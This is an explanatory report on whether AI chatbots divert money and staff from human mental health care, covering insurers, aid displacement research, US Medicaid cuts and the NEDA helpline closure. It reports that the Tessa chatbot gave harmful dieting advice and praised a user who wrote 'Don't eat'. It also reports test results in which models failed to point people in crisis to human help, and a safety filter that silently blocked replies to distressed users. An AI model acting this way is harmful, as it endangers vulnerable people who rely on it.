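Pear Therapeutics, an American company, sold apps that doctors could prescribe for addiction and insomnia. The Food and Drug Administration had authorised them, but authorisation doesn't oblige any insurer to pay. *Pear Therapeutics' Failure* (Tai, Goh and colleagues, 2023) reports that Pear took in $12.7 million in 2022 and made an operating loss of $123.4 million. Most of its revenue came from state Medicaid programmes, which insure people on low incomes. Pear filed for bankruptcy in April 2023.

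Pear's chief executive, Corey McCann, blamed insurers for refusing to pay for treatments that he said worked and saved money. Insurers wanted evidence on how digital therapeutics compared with other mental health care and whether they would recover their costs. Another Pear app, for schizophrenia, had done no better than a placebo app in a trial of 112 people. Pear also spent six times its revenue on sales and administration, so insurers' refusals alone don't explain its collapse. But Pear should have found its apps easier to sell if insurers had seen them as a cheap way to replace counsellors.

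Germany is a better test because its insurers have to pay. Doctors there have been able to prescribe approved health apps since 2020, and patients can also ask their insurer for one directly. GKV-Spitzenverband (2026), the association of Germany's statutory health insurers, counts 1.6 million uses by the end of 2025, at a cost of about €400 million. Use rose by 63% in 2025, but one obesity app accounted for 44% of that year's use. Apps for mental illness account for only 27% of use since the scheme began. At the average cost of about €250 per use, they have cost roughly €110 million in just over five years.

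The scheme has wasted some money. Companies set their own prices for the first year, which average €544, compared with €227 after negotiation. Insurers can't reclaim what they pay in that year, even if the app turns out not to work. Of the 74 apps that joined the scheme, 16 lost their place because their makers couldn't prove a benefit. Insurers had paid about €7.5 million for those 16 apps in their first year. The rules also exempt apps that rely mainly on AI from the price caps on other apps.

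Insurers have responded by demanding lower prices and better evidence. Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Ruf nach neuen Regeln für Finanzierung digitaler Gesundheitsanwendungen* (2026) reports that the AOK, a federation of insurers, wants to stop manufacturers from setting their own prices in the first year and to end payment for unproven apps. The AOK also says that the apps can usefully supplement treatment by a doctor or therapist but usually can't replace it. *Stellungnahme zum DiGA-Bericht des GKV-Spitzenverbandes 2025* (2026), from the medical technology industry association BVMed, argues that looking at the apps' cost alone is too narrow because they form part of a patient's wider care. That is a fair point, but it applies equally to claims that the apps save money.

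German doctors haven't been quick to replace their own care with apps either. Brecher, Kraft and colleagues (2026) report in *Built to Run, but Stuck in First Gear?* that only a small proportion regularly prescribe them. Some doctors doubt the evidence, and some complain that insurers pay doctors too little for their work compared with the price of an app. The complaint about pay shows how software and human care can compete for money, but it isn't evidence that anyone has moved money from one to the other.

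In both countries, then, payers mostly resisted the cost of software, and nothing in either record shows them cutting therapy to fund it. Such cuts would be hard to detect in the German record because GKV-Spitzenverband reports what insurers spend on apps, not what they would otherwise have spent on psychotherapy. Its data also don't link uses to individual patients, so they can't show who gave up a therapist for an app.

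Payers' reluctance also offers less protection against free chatbots. An insurer that pays €227 for three months of an app has a reason to ask what it gets for the money. When patients use ChatGPT for free or pay for it themselves, the insurer doesn't have to decide whether it is worth paying for.

### What users lose when a vendor closes

Software companies can fail even where insurers have to pay them. Nine makers of German health apps had declared insolvency by the end of 2025, and some have left the market.

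If the maker of a guided internet therapy program closes, patients lose the program, perhaps halfway through treatment, but they still have a practitioner who knows their case and can arrange something else. People who relied on Woebot alone had no such practitioner when the app closed in 2025. Anyone who had given up a place on a waiting list because the app was helping would have to rejoin at the back.

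A vendor's closure also creates a problem for the clinic, which depends on how the clinic used the time it saved. Suppose the maker of the PTSD program in the earlier example closes just as 1,000 new patients are about to start. The clinic now needs another 5,000 hours to treat them face to face. If it has promised those hours to 500 other people, it still has the therapists but has to make somebody wait. If it cut five posts, it has to recruit and train replacements while 1,000 people wait. A clinic therefore needs a plan for the vendor's closure before it commits the saved time, and its contract can require the vendor to help.

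## Checking whether budgets for human services shrink

A clinic can reuse every hour that software saves and still have its funding cut in the next budget. Its funder may conclude that chatbots now meet part of the need. Patients who rely on a chatbot may stop demanding a better clinic, and voters who hear about a cheap remedy may become less willing to fund an expensive one. Any of these would be diversion and would raise C in the earlier formula, which is the number of further courses of human help that a funder cuts. Nobody seems to have measured these effects for AI, but researchers have studied similar ones in foreign aid, private services and climate policy.

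### When another source covers the need

Funders pay for many services out of one budget. When an outside source covers part of the need for one service, extra money for that service does less good, so the funder has a reason to spend it elsewhere. A health ministry acting in good faith might see people on its therapy waiting list coping with the help of a chatbot and sensibly put next year's increase into cancer care.

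Foreign aid for health is the closest well-studied example, because donors pay for care that the recipient government might otherwise have funded. *Public financing of health in developing countries* (Lu, Schneider and colleagues, 2010) compared aid with governments' own health spending from 1995 to 2006. It estimated that for every dollar of health aid they received, governments moved between 43 cents and $1.14 of their own money to other priorities. Where non-governmental organisations received most of the aid, governments' own health spending seemed to rise. A later defence of the study by members of the same team, *More Data and Appropriate Statistical Methods Needed to Fully Measure the Displacement* (Murray, Dieleman and colleagues, 2013), estimates 46 cents per dollar, with a 95% confidence interval of 24 to 67 cents.

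Batniji and Bendavid (2012), in *Retraction*, quickly withdrew a reanalysis in which they had attributed these results to outliers and questionable data. They had accidentally left out the controls for fixed differences between countries. When they included those controls, their results were similar to the original ones.

David Roodman's objection has held up better. In the Center for Global Development's *The Aid Fungibility Debate and Medical Journal Peer Review* (2012), he points out that governments that spend little on health may attract more aid, in which case the low spending came first. Lu and colleagues had used a statistical method designed to rule this out. But researchers can miss the method's failures when they use too many instruments, the variables used to isolate the effect of aid. When Roodman cut the number of instruments, a test of the method's assumptions began to fail.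 He accepts that aid and low government spending may go together, but does not think anyone has shown why.

More recent data suggest a smaller effect, at least at first. In *Aid, debt, International Monetary Fund conditionalities and domestic health financing*, Federspiel and Borghi (2026) studied 105 countries from 2005 to 2019. A 1% rise in health aid given through the government was associated with a 0.026% fall in the government's own health spending the next year, both measured relative to the size of the economy. At the average levels in their data, that is very roughly 16 cents less government spending per dollar of aid. Because each year's spending depends heavily on the last, the same model implies that the effect would grow to about 50 cents if the aid continued, which is close to the older estimate. But the effect disappeared when Federspiel and Borghi measured spending per person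 instead.

The studies agree more on the effect of how aid arrives. Federspiel and Borghi found no sign that aid outside the government's budget displaced government spending. In CSAE's *Fungibility and off-budget aid*, the economist Van de Sijpe likewise found that technical assistance, which mostly bypasses government accounts, displaced little of it. Researchers from the institute behind the original study replied in *The fungibility of health aid* (2013) that his conclusions were overstated. By analogy, a chatbot that a health ministry buys for its clinics should pose a higher risk of diversion than people's use of ChatGPT at home, which budget officers don't see.

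The amounts displaced by aid don't carry over to AI, because aid is money, which a government can use to pay nurses while it spends its own money on roads. A chatbot can't pay anyone, so a funder will move money only if it believes the chatbot meets a need. Batniji and Bendavid (2013), in *Considerations in Assessing the Evidence and Implications of Aid Displacement*, cite evidence that richer governments move money too, with American states and localities displacing 10 to 75 cents of every grant dollar from higher levels of government. Some funders try to prevent this with maintenance-of-effort rules, which require recipients to keep up their own spending.

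Batniji and Bendavid also argue that where displaced money goes matters more than how much is displaced. A government that cuts its health budget may save lives on balance if it spends the money on a water treatment plant, but not if it buys cars for the cabinet. The same applies to a council that cuts counselling because of a chatbot. An evaluator should record the cut as diversion, then find out what the council spent the money on.

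Governments that cut their own spending when aid rises may not restore it when aid falls. Researchers found that a $1 increase in aid reduced governments' own spending by 62 cents, but a $1 decrease had no detectable effect, though the estimate for decreases was imprecise. Similarly, a clinic whose funder cut money for therapists because of a chatbot may not get that money back if the chatbot's vendor closes.

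### When users leave and stop complaining

The economist Albert Hirschman argued in 1970 that people who are unhappy with a service can leave it or complain, and that those who can easily leave have less reason to complain. By this reasoning, a patient who gets tired of waiting for a clinic and relies on ChatGPT instead stops phoning the manager and writing to her member of parliament. With fewer complaints, politicians have less reason to protect the clinic's budget, so the service gets worse and more patients leave.

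James and John (2021), in *Testing Hirschman's exit, voice, and loyalty model*, tested the link between leaving and complaining. They asked 1,528 British adults to imagine that their family doctor's practice had gone from outstanding to poor, and randomly assigned them to have no other practice nearby, one alternative or four. The three groups were about equally likely to say they would complain, alone or with other patients.

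The experiment is evidence against a simple version of Hirschman's theory, but it tested only the effect of being able to leave, and the alternative was another NHS practice. Patients who switch practices still depend on the NHS budget, while someone who replaces therapy with a chatbot may not feel dependent on it.

In 2008, families in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh entered a lottery for vouchers that paid for four years at a private primary school. Davies surveyed 1,202 of these households five years later for *The Lessons Private Schools Teach* (2023). On most measures, including voting, campaigning and local politics, winners were about as politically active as losers. But winners' views on what the state should provide had shifted, and they had become more comfortable paying privately for other services that the government provides.

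British survey data suggest a similar shift. *Public and private choice in UK health insurance* (Hall and Preston, 1998) found that people who took out private medical insurance became less supportive of public health spending. People who already dislike public spending may be more likely to buy insurance, but the estimated effect of insurance on support grew when Hall and Preston allowed for influence in both directions.

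Busemeyer and Iversen (2020), in *The Welfare State with Private Alternatives*, set out a model of why this might happen. Everyone pays the same tax rate and receives the same public benefit, and people can also spend part of their income on a private alternative. In the model, the tax rate that someone prefers is:

Preferred tax rate = (a − p(a + r)) / (1 + a)

Here a is how much people value the service compared with their other spending, p is the share of income they spend on the private alternative, and r is their income divided by the average. Suppose a is 0.25. With no private alternative, people at every income prefer a tax rate of 20%. If people spend 5% of their income on the alternative, someone on an average income prefers 15% and someone on twice the average prefers 11%. The preferred rate falls more for richer people because 5% of their income buys more of the alternative.

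A free chatbot would work differently because it offers the same thing to rich and poor. If people thought it as good as public help costing 5% of average income, the same model would give a preferred tax rate of 16% for everyone, so support would fall at every income level instead of mainly among the rich. But this assumes that people see the chatbot as a substitute for public help. Those who think it useless in a crisis would still want to pay for clinics.

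Busemeyer and Iversen tested their model with a 2006 survey in 20 rich countries. They compared pensions, which people can also buy privately, with unemployment benefits, which had hardly any private market. Where unemployment benefits favoured the poor more, richer people objected more to spending on them. The pattern reversed for pensions, as the model predicts for a service with private alternatives. Support for pension spending was also higher in countries where the state paid a larger share of pensions, though this result just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The data cover a single year, and Busemeyer and Iversen acknowledge that weak public support could have encouraged private alternatives rather than resulted from them.

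In long-run data from 20 rich countries, public pensions and private life insurance have usually grown together. Governments substituted one for the other mainly when they already favoured markets over state provision. A chatbot may therefore have little effect on a budget that politicians want to protect, but give politicians who want cuts a convenient argument.

### When a cheap remedy weakens support for a costly one

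People can also turn against an expensive policy when a cheaper one is available, even if they don't use the cheaper one themselves. In six survey experiments published in 2019, American researchers asked people whether they would introduce a carbon tax. Some could also choose a "nudge" that signed households up to renewable energy unless they opted out. They could choose both, so supporting the nudge didn't require giving up the tax.

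| Who answered, and about what | Support for the costly policy alone or first | Support with the nudge alongside or first |
|---|---|---|
| 201 adults, carbon tax | 70% | 55% |
| Adults told that the carbon tax would raise living costs | 45% | 26% |
| The same, but with an unrelated nudge about pensions | 44% | 44% |
| Adults asked about expanding Social Security, with a savings nudge | 59% | 41% |
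| Graduates of a public policy school, carbon tax | 76% | 59% |

The pensions result shows that people lost interest in the tax only when the nudge addressed the same problem, so they weren't simply reluctant to choose two policies. Many of the policy school graduates had worked in government, so expertise doesn't seem to protect against the effect. But the size of the effect varied, and one experiment found drops of only about eight points, which could have been due to chance.

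This was partly because participants overrated the nudge. They generally thought it at least as effective as a carbon tax, which would cut emissions far more. In the last experiment, support for the tax was 60% among people who considered the nudge first, but 72% among those who also learned how little the nudge would achieve. About 80% of both groups supported the nudge. If the same holds for chatbots, a minister could launch one without weakening support for therapy by being frank about how little it does for people with severe illness. Promising that AI will solve the waiting list would probably do more damage.

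The choices were hypothetical, and people made them within minutes of reading about the policies. A carbon tax is also unusually unpopular once people think about its cost, whereas more therapists would benefit many of the voters who pay for them. The experiments make this kind of diversion plausible for AI, but they can't show how large it would be or whether it would last until a budget vote.

### The dispute over AI in rural America

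In the summer of 2025 President Trump signed the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which will cut Medicaid spending by more than $900 billion over ten years compared with previous plans. Rural hospitals depend heavily on Medicaid, and more than 190 of them had already closed between 2005 and early 2024. The Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *Fact-Checking Dr Oz' Claims About Rural Health Investments* cites an estimate that rural areas will lose $127 billion of the federal money.

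To offset some of the loss, Republicans in Congress added a five-year, $50 billion Rural Health Transformation Program to the same law. Even if states receive all of it, the money would replace only about 39% of the projected rural loss. The program also doesn't match funding closely to need, because it splits half the money equally between states. Texas has about thirty times as many rural residents as New Jersey but gets only about twice as much.

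In February 2026, Mehmet Oz, who runs the federal agency in charge of Medicaid, told a conference on mental health and addiction that "AI-based avatars" were the best way to help some rural communities. According to Michigan Public's *Dr. Oz pushes AI avatars as a fix for rural health care* (2026), Oz said AI could multiply doctors' reach at least fivefold, and suggested using robots for ultrasound scans of pregnant women. After criticism, the agency said Oz wanted to extend clinicians' reach, not replace them. Oz has also described the rural fund as a 50% increase on what Medicaid spends in rural health systems, but the Georgetown centre rejects that claim because it ignores the cuts.

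Carrie Henning-Smith, who studies rural health at the University of Minnesota, warned of a two-tier system in which only people with money see a human. She added that a nurse's salary stays in the town where the nurse works, whereas payments for AI go to Silicon Valley. Comparisons of patients' health leave out this cost to small towns.

Defenders mostly made a narrower case than Oz. Matt Faustman, whose company sells AI tools to clinics, said paperwork can take 30% to 40% of a clinician's time and that automating it would free time for patients. States' plans for the fund are often closer to automating paperwork than to avatars. KFF Health News' *Patients Wary of Governments, Companies Pushing AI as a Rural Healthcare Solution* describes proposals to use AI for notes, billing and referrals, and some for chatbots and diagnosis. But Phillip Mues, who manages technology at a Nebraska hospital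 that already uses AI to write notes, doubts that it can save enough money to keep a failing rural hospital open.

Congress cut Medicaid months before Oz's speech, and none of these accounts suggests that lawmakers did so because they expected AI to fill the gap. On present evidence, then, AI didn't cause the cuts, but it could help make them permanent. If Congress later refuses to restore the money because avatars are supposedly serving rural towns, that would be diversion.

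A second risk is that some states may use the rural fund to buy AI even where they would rather hire nurses, because money that lasts five years is easier to spend on software than on permanent staff. The reporting rules would make this hard to detect. The federal agency has no specific requirements for AI, and many states mention tracking only how widely clinics adopt it in their applications. Vermont, for example, asks organisations that buy note-taking software how many clinicians and patients it serves, but not how much time it saves. Texas will at least require organisations to report cost savings.

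### How AI could increase funding instead

AI could also lead funders to spend more on human services. The intake chatbot that Habicht and colleagues studied brought in more referrals. If the additional people referred join a waiting list, funders can see a need that nobody had counted. Chatbots can also encourage users to see a professional, and Faustman expects them to direct patients to the right one.

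Foreign aid offers some precedent for this. Batniji and Bendavid cite a detailed study of Rwanda, Honduras and Thailand, where governments increased their own spending on HIV as donors gave more. They suggest that aid is less likely to displace local money when it extends existing programmes instead of paying for what the government already funds. A chatbot that finds new patients for a clinic is closer to extending a programme than one that offers the clinic's own treatment. But visible need doesn't guarantee funding, as England's waiting list of 1.4 million shows.

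AI could also make human care cheaper. Suppose software cuts the cost of a course of therapy from £500 to £400. A clinic with £500,000 could then provide 1,250 courses instead of 1,000. If the funder wants exactly 1,250, its spending stays the same. If it decides the lower price justifies offering more than that, spending rises. But if it is content with 1,000, it can cut the budget by £100,000 without reducing the number of people treated. A falling budget is therefore not always a sign of harm, so an evaluator needs to track the number of courses provided as well as the money spent.

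No published study appears to have tested directly whether the availability of AI changes support for funding human services. Researchers could easily adapt the nudge experiments by asking a random sample of voters whether the government should pay for more therapists, after telling some of them, chosen at random, about a free AI therapy service. A third group could also read how the service compares with a therapist, and a fourth could read about an unrelated use of AI, such as weather forecasting. Becker's Behavioral Health's *Majority of Americans oppose mental health funding cuts* reports a November 2025 poll in which 64% of American adults thought the country spent too little on mental health. To have a good chance of detecting a five-point drop from that level, researchers would need about 1,500 people in each group.

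Such an experiment would measure opinions, which may not affect budgets. A health service that offers patients a chatbot by lottery could go further and survey winners and losers some years later, as Davies did in India. It could ask whether they had complained about a service, contacted a politician or changed their minds about public spending.

### What to track in the budget

An organisation can close a service outright, as an American eating disorder charity did with its helpline while promoting a chatbot. In a large public service, diversion would probably be slower and harder to see. A vacancy might go unfilled one year and the budget might rise by less the next, so an evaluator who looks only for cuts would miss the diversion.

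Suppose two regions each spend £10 million a year on therapy staff, and one introduces a chatbot. Two years later, the region with the chatbot spends £10.3 million and the other spends £10.8 million. The region with the chatbot has increased its budget, but if both budgets would otherwise have grown equally, it is spending £0.5 million a year less than it would have without the chatbot. That would fund 1,000 courses of therapy at £500 each. If none of those courses were places that chatbot users had given up, all 1,000 belong in C.

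The comparison should start at least three years before the AI service is announced, because a manager who expects the software may stop hiring early. Data from those years also help answer Roodman's objection that a region may buy a chatbot because its budget is already in trouble. If the region's spending was falling behind before then, the chatbot probably isn't the main cause. Tracking should continue for several years after the launch, and after the vendor leaves if that happens, to see whether the money comes back.

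Murray and colleagues write that detecting whether aid displaces government spending requires data on the aid, the government's own spending by sector, and its tax revenue. For AI, the equivalents are spending on AI, the funder's own spending on each human service, and its total budget. Without the total budget, an evaluator can't tell whether a funder spent less on therapy because it lost faith in therapy or because it had less money for everything.

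Money for AI can be hard to find in the accounts. *Building and Governing AI Systems* (Yoo, Watkins and colleagues, 2026) describes it reaching American human services through government contracts, federal grants, insurers' budgets and philanthropy. A council that moves £500,000 from counsellors to software licences can report an unchanged mental health budget, so budgets need to list staff and software separately.

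| What to track | What would suggest diversion | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| The funder's own spending on staff, after inflation | It falls behind similar areas after the AI arrives | It was already falling behind |
| Spending on AI, including grants and donations | It rises as spending on staff falls | The grant could pay only for technology |
| Posts funded and posts filled | The number of funded posts falls | Funded posts are empty because nobody applied |
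| Courses of human help completed | They fall although people still need them | Patients now need longer courses |
| Waiting times and eligibility rules | Waits grow or rules tighten as posts disappear | The AI has brought in more referrals |
| Distress in surveys of the whole population | It stays level while referrals to the clinic fall | People are getting human help elsewhere |
| Budget papers and minutes | Officials give AI as a reason for the cut | They had already decided on the cut |

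No single row is enough to show diversion. A shorter waiting list could mean that the clinic is treating more people, but if funded posts are falling and surveys show as much distress as before, people have probably given up asking for help. The strongest evidence of diversion would be a fall in funded posts that begins after the AI arrives, doesn't occur in similar areas without it, and appears alongside budget papers that cite the AI.

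When a change affects the whole country at once, as the Medicaid cuts did and free chatbots do, an evaluator can't compare areas but can compare services within the same budget. Chatbots might replace some counselling but can't treat fractures, so if a funder cuts counselling more than fracture clinics once chatbots become popular, AI may be part of the reason. This is weaker evidence, because counselling may always have been easier to cut. An evaluator could check this by looking at how the funder treated the two services before chatbots became popular.

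## Deciding whether a chatbot should replace or support a helpline

In 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity, tried to replace its helpline with a chatbot within a couple of months. Whether that could have worked depends on what the people who answer a helpline do.

### What a helpline does

Helpline workers listen, judge how much danger a caller is in, refer callers to other services and, if necessary, contact the emergency services.

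A chatbot can do some of the listening, at any hour and for any number of people at once, and trials suggest that chatbots slightly ease depression on average. But some callers want to talk to a person who has been through the same thing, and many of NEDA's volunteers had recovered from eating disorders.

Chatbots can also make a first judgement of risk, but not reliably. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) describes how the company Mpathic tested six major models. The models mostly avoided dangerous answers about suicide, but struggled when signs of risk were subtle or built up over a long conversation.

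Referral is easy to automate if it only means giving someone a phone number, but the chatbot usually can't tell whether they called. Emergency contact is the hardest part to automate because a human has to respond. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) describes a feature that lets adults name a trusted contact, but a friend isn't a trained responder and may be asleep.

There is some evidence that human crisis lines save lives. KFF's *988 Enters Its Fourth Year as Demand Grows* (2026) cites a study of 988, the number Americans can call or text in a mental health crisis. In the years after 988 launched in July 2022, suicide deaths among people aged 15 to 34 were about 11% lower than expected without it. Other changes over that period could explain part of the difference.

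### How NEDA closed its helpline

NEDA had run its phone and online helpline for more than 20 years, and nearly 70,000 people used it in 2022. *National Eating Disorder Association replaces human helpline staff with an AI chatbot* (Morris, 2023) reports that the helpline had six paid staff and about 200 volunteers. WHYY's *National Eating Disorders Association phases out human helpline, pivots to chatbot*, the most detailed account of the closure, reports 90 to 165 volunteers at any one time.

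During the pandemic, the number of contacts more than doubled, and more of them were emergencies. One volunteer, a college student working from her dorm room, recalled a suicidal girl who said she was 11 and whose parents had told her they didn't believe in eating disorders. Staff burned out, and many left. Those who stayed asked managers for a safer workplace in September 2022, then voted to form a union. On 27 March 2023, they told NEDA the vote was official. Four days later, managers told them their jobs would end in June and a chatbot called Tessa would be ready by about 1 June.

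Managers gave two main reasons, liability and delay. New rules required NEDA to report self-harm, suicidal callers and child abuse, which raised its insurance premiums, and its volunteers had no crisis training. The helpline also couldn't respond immediately to 46% of first contacts, and some people waited 6 to 11 days for a reply.

A rough calculation suggests that the helpline was short of people. The average chat or text conversation lasts 35 minutes in the Minnesota Department of Health's *988 Minnesota Lifeline Data*. At that length, one conversation a year with each of 70,000 people would take about 41,000 hours. Each volunteer would have to spend almost five hours a week in continuous conversation if there were 165 volunteers, and almost nine if there were 90.

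But a shortage of people is also a reason to hire more of them, which is what the staff wanted. In *Chatbots Can’t Care Like We Do*, Abbie Harper, one of the dismissed workers, calls the closure retaliation for organising. Her union said NEDA had put money into a chatbot instead of training and adequate staffing. NEDA denied that the closure had anything to do with the union. Four days is too short to plan the closure of a helpline, so managers had probably decided before the vote became official. The decision could still have been retaliation, because they had known about the staff's complaints for six months.

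Tessa could not do the helpline's job. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, the psychologist whose team created it with NEDA's funding, said it wasn't a "listening ear, maybe like the helpline was." It led users through a several-week course on body image, using a limited set of prepared replies. In a small study, college students who used it became less worried about their weight and shape than a control group, and the difference was still there after six months. In another study by the same team, a user who was asked to set a healthy eating goal wrote "Don't eat," and Tessa congratulated them on their hard work. The team therefore knew of this risk before NEDA announced that Tessa would take over.

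Sharon Maxwell, an activist who had had an eating disorder, tried Tessa and said that everything it suggested was something that had contributed to her illness. According to *National Eating Disorder Association shuts down A.I. chatbot* (Morris, 2023), NEDA officials first called her account a lie in a post, then deleted the post after she sent screenshots. Alexis Conason, a psychologist who treats eating disorders, got similar advice from Tessa. NEDA took the chatbot offline at the end of May, saying that "the current version" might have given harmful information. That version may have differed from the one in the studies.

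NEDA closed the helpline anyway, in May according to WHYY or on 1 June according to the union. Its vice president recommended the 988 crisis line, which is still running, for people in crisis. But a girl who wants to know how to tell her parents about bulimia may not think she is in crisis. The union pointed to other charities that support people with eating disorders directly. Specialist lines can also close without AI replacing them. In 2025, for example, 988 lost its service for young LGBTQ+ people, which had handled 10% of its contacts.

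The closure counts as diversion if Tessa influenced the decision. It probably did, because managers told volunteers about the closure and the move to AI in the same email. But the liability and delays would have existed without Tessa, so NEDA might have closed the helpline anyway. Being able to announce a chatbot would at least have made the closure easier to defend.

### Designs that keep people answering

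Faith Fischetti, a 22-year-old volunteer, tried Tessa after hearing about the closure and got links unrelated to her questions. She wondered why NEDA couldn't use a chatbot to screen people around the clock and send those in crisis to a hotline, while running a human helpline for everyone else. This would have addressed both of the managers' concerns, provided the chatbot could recognise a crisis.

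A more modest version would have the chatbot answer only simple questions, such as where to find a specialist. These conversations are short, so handing them over saves relatively little volunteer time. If 30% of the 70,000 people want only this kind of information and a volunteer needs 15 minutes to give it, the chatbot would handle 21,000 conversations but free only 5,250 hours, or 13% of the total. A frightened person may also start with a simple question, so the chatbot should offer a human from the beginning, not only after it detects danger.

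AI can also rank the queue so that volunteers answer the people at greatest risk first. Suppose a helpline has 100 people waiting, 10 of them at high risk, and enough volunteers to answer 20 an hour. In order of arrival, the average wait is two and a half hours. If the software moves 20 people to the front, including 8 of the 10 at high risk, those 8 wait half an hour on average, while the 2 it missed wait three hours. The average for all 10 falls from two and a half hours to one. The average for all 100 doesn't change, because ranking adds no volunteers. A quiet caller whose risk the software underestimates is worse off than before, though a maximum wait for everyone would limit that harm.

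Training volunteers is the least risky use, because humans still answer every caller. It would also address NEDA's complaint that its volunteers had no crisis training. A model can play a distressed caller while a new volunteer practises, and perhaps comment afterwards, which would be useful to a helpline with only two supervisors. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), a test of how models respond to people in crisis, used a panel of three models to grade the replies. The panel agreed with clinicians slightly more often than the clinicians agreed with one another, partly because taking the majority of three grades smooths out individual errors. But clinicians had first specified what a good reply to each person should contain, and someone would have to do the same for practice calls. The helpline would also need to check whether volunteers who trained this way did better with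 real callers.

### When a general chatbot refers someone

Many people in crisis now talk to a general chatbot first. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* explains that ChatGPT refers people who express suicidal intent to 988 in the United States, to Samaritans in the UK, and to a directory of helplines elsewhere.

In *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (TIME, October 2026), Nix reported that chatbots are good at spotting distress but frequently fail to refer people to help. The research behind the article was almost certainly DistressBench, from the company Scale AI. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's side of 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm, and Rein and colleagues tested 25 models on them. Even when a model met every criterion for recognising the crisis, it missed at least one criterion for directing the person to help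 35.3% of the time. The best model did so 15.9% of the time.

In about 35% of the conversations in which a model recognised a crisis, its response fell short, mostly because it was incomplete or too general. Rein and colleagues examined 200 of these conversations and found that the model offered no route to human help at all in 5.5% and none in its final reply in 18%, which works out at about 2% and 6% of all the conversations in which a model recognised the crisis. Voss (2026), in *35% of AI Chatbots Fail Mental Crisis Interventions*, misreads the 35% as the share of conversations in which the models saw that someone was suicidal and did not direct them to a hotline.

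The 35.3% also leaves out the roughly one third of conversations in which the model didn't fully recognise the crisis. Some of those replies may have been fine, because clinicians disagreed about whether a reply has to name the person's distress or can simply respond to it. But a model that misses a crisis altogether is unlikely to refer the person for help, so the figure exaggerates one problem and omits some probable failures to refer.

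High scores don't necessarily mean good care either. The top model's replies had a median length of 747 words, compared with 320 for a typical model. Longer replies met more of the criteria, but someone in crisis may not read that much. Another model, tested with its provider's safety filter on, returned nothing in 7.5% of conversations. The filter blocked about a third of the conversations in which the user was becoming agitated, but fewer than 1% of those about planning suicide.

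A good referral achieves little if the person ignores it, and Platformer, a technology newsletter, points out that a message with a hotline number is easy to ignore. Voss reports that Kelly Zuromski of Crisis Text Line, an American charity that counsels people by text, has said it is uncertain who follows through and whether the handoff works. DistressBench can't measure either because its conversations are fictional and end with the model's reply.

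Some people do contact a helpline after a chatbot refers them. *Helpline spunout.ie reports rise in AI chatbot referrals of young people* (Casey, 2026) reports that more young people are coming from chatbots to the messaging line run by the Irish youth service spunout. They are more distressed than others and take longer to calm. When volunteers or staff can't calm someone, the service brings in the emergency services.

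Chatbots may be reaching desperate young people who would never have contacted a helpline, in which case the heavier workload would reflect expanded access. Or young people may be talking to a chatbot for weeks and reaching a human only once they are much worse, which would be substitution. Chatbots may also be mentioning helplines only in serious cases. Spunout could learn a lot by asking people, once they are safe, how long they had been talking to the chatbot and whether they would otherwise have got in touch sooner.

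### How many people a national line would have to answer

If chatbots got better at persuading people to contact crisis lines, those lines would need staff to answer them. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026), a summary of an interview with one of the company's product leaders, puts weekly users at 1.2 billion. Together, these figures imply that about 1.8 million people worldwide show such signs each week.

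OpenAI's estimate doesn't include a figure for the United States. If 15% of users are American, the US figure would be 270,000 a week. That adds up to 14 million a year, counting each person once for every week in which they show these signs. By comparison, 988 received more than 8 million contacts in 2025, according to a government announcement reposted on a website of the mental health charity NAMI (2026). Since late 2025 it has often received around 700,000 contacts a month, or about 160,000 a week.

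The extra demand depends on how many of the 270,000 contact 988 but would not have done so otherwise. The table assumes that each of them chats or texts for 35 minutes, as in Minnesota, and that a counsellor spends 20 hours a week in conversation, with one person at a time.

| Share of the 270,000 who newly contact 988 | Extra contacts a week | Increase in 988's contacts | Extra counsellors needed |
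|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2,700 | 2% | 80 |
| 5% | 13,500 | 8% | 390 |
| 10% | 27,000 | 17% | 790 |
| 25% | 67,500 | 42% | 1,970 |
| 50% | 135,000 | 84% | 3,940 |

Contacts to the 988 Lifeline grew by 11.5% between the first quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *4 Years Later, 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Shows Successes and Opportunities* (2026). If about 7% of these ChatGPT users responded by contacting 988, they would add as many contacts again. Centres would struggle to handle the increase, since KFF reports that about three in four already had staff shortages in 2025.

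These numbers are rough. OpenAI published the 0.15% in October 2025, when ChatGPT had a different model and fewer users, and warned that the estimate could change materially. Its system also flags some people who aren't suicidal. If only 10% of users are American, every figure in the table falls by a third. The staffing figures also fall if more people phone, because Minnesota's calls average 15 minutes. But the figures may also be too low, because they leave out other chatbots and people whose signs of risk are less explicit.

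Even so, by this arithmetic, making referrals easier to act on could strain helplines far more than making them more often. If the final reply offers no route to help in about 6% of recognised crises, fixing that would increase referrals by about 7% at most. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Platformer that the company was exploring ways to connect people with mental health experts or make it easier to call a hotline. If a button for this raised the response rate from 5% to 10%, 988 would need another 400 counsellors. That isn't a reason to withhold the button, but OpenAI should warn the crisis line before launching it, and ChatGPT would still need something useful to offer when nobody answers.

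### Checks before and after a change

Before changing anything, a helpline should spend a few months recording why people get in touch, how many are in danger, how long they wait and whether they reach the services it recommends. NEDA's managers called its helpline a referral and information service, while the volunteers described hearing from suicidal children. A chatbot suited to giving referrals and information could be dangerous for a suicidal child.

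The helpline should then test the exact version that will go live, with its safety filters on. It could use *DistressBench*, since Rein and colleagues will score a model on unpublished conversations, or *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026), which clinicians have validated for mental health support chatbots. People who have had the condition should also try to make the chatbot fail. Maxwell found Tessa's problems by using it, and NEDA had dozens of volunteers who could have done the same before the announcement.

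If the chatbot passes, the helpline can offer it to a random half of the people who get in touch, with a human one click away, and compare the two halves. The helpline should also ask any line that will receive referrals whether it can take them.

The usual performance measures would be misleading after the chatbot launches. GAO, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reports that the agency responsible for 988 mainly tracks the number of contacts, the share answered and the time to answer. A chatbot that replaced every counsellor would score well on all three because it would answer everyone instantly. The helpline needs to measure how many people reached a human when they wanted one, how many acted on a referral, and how those who agreed to a follow-up message were doing a week later.

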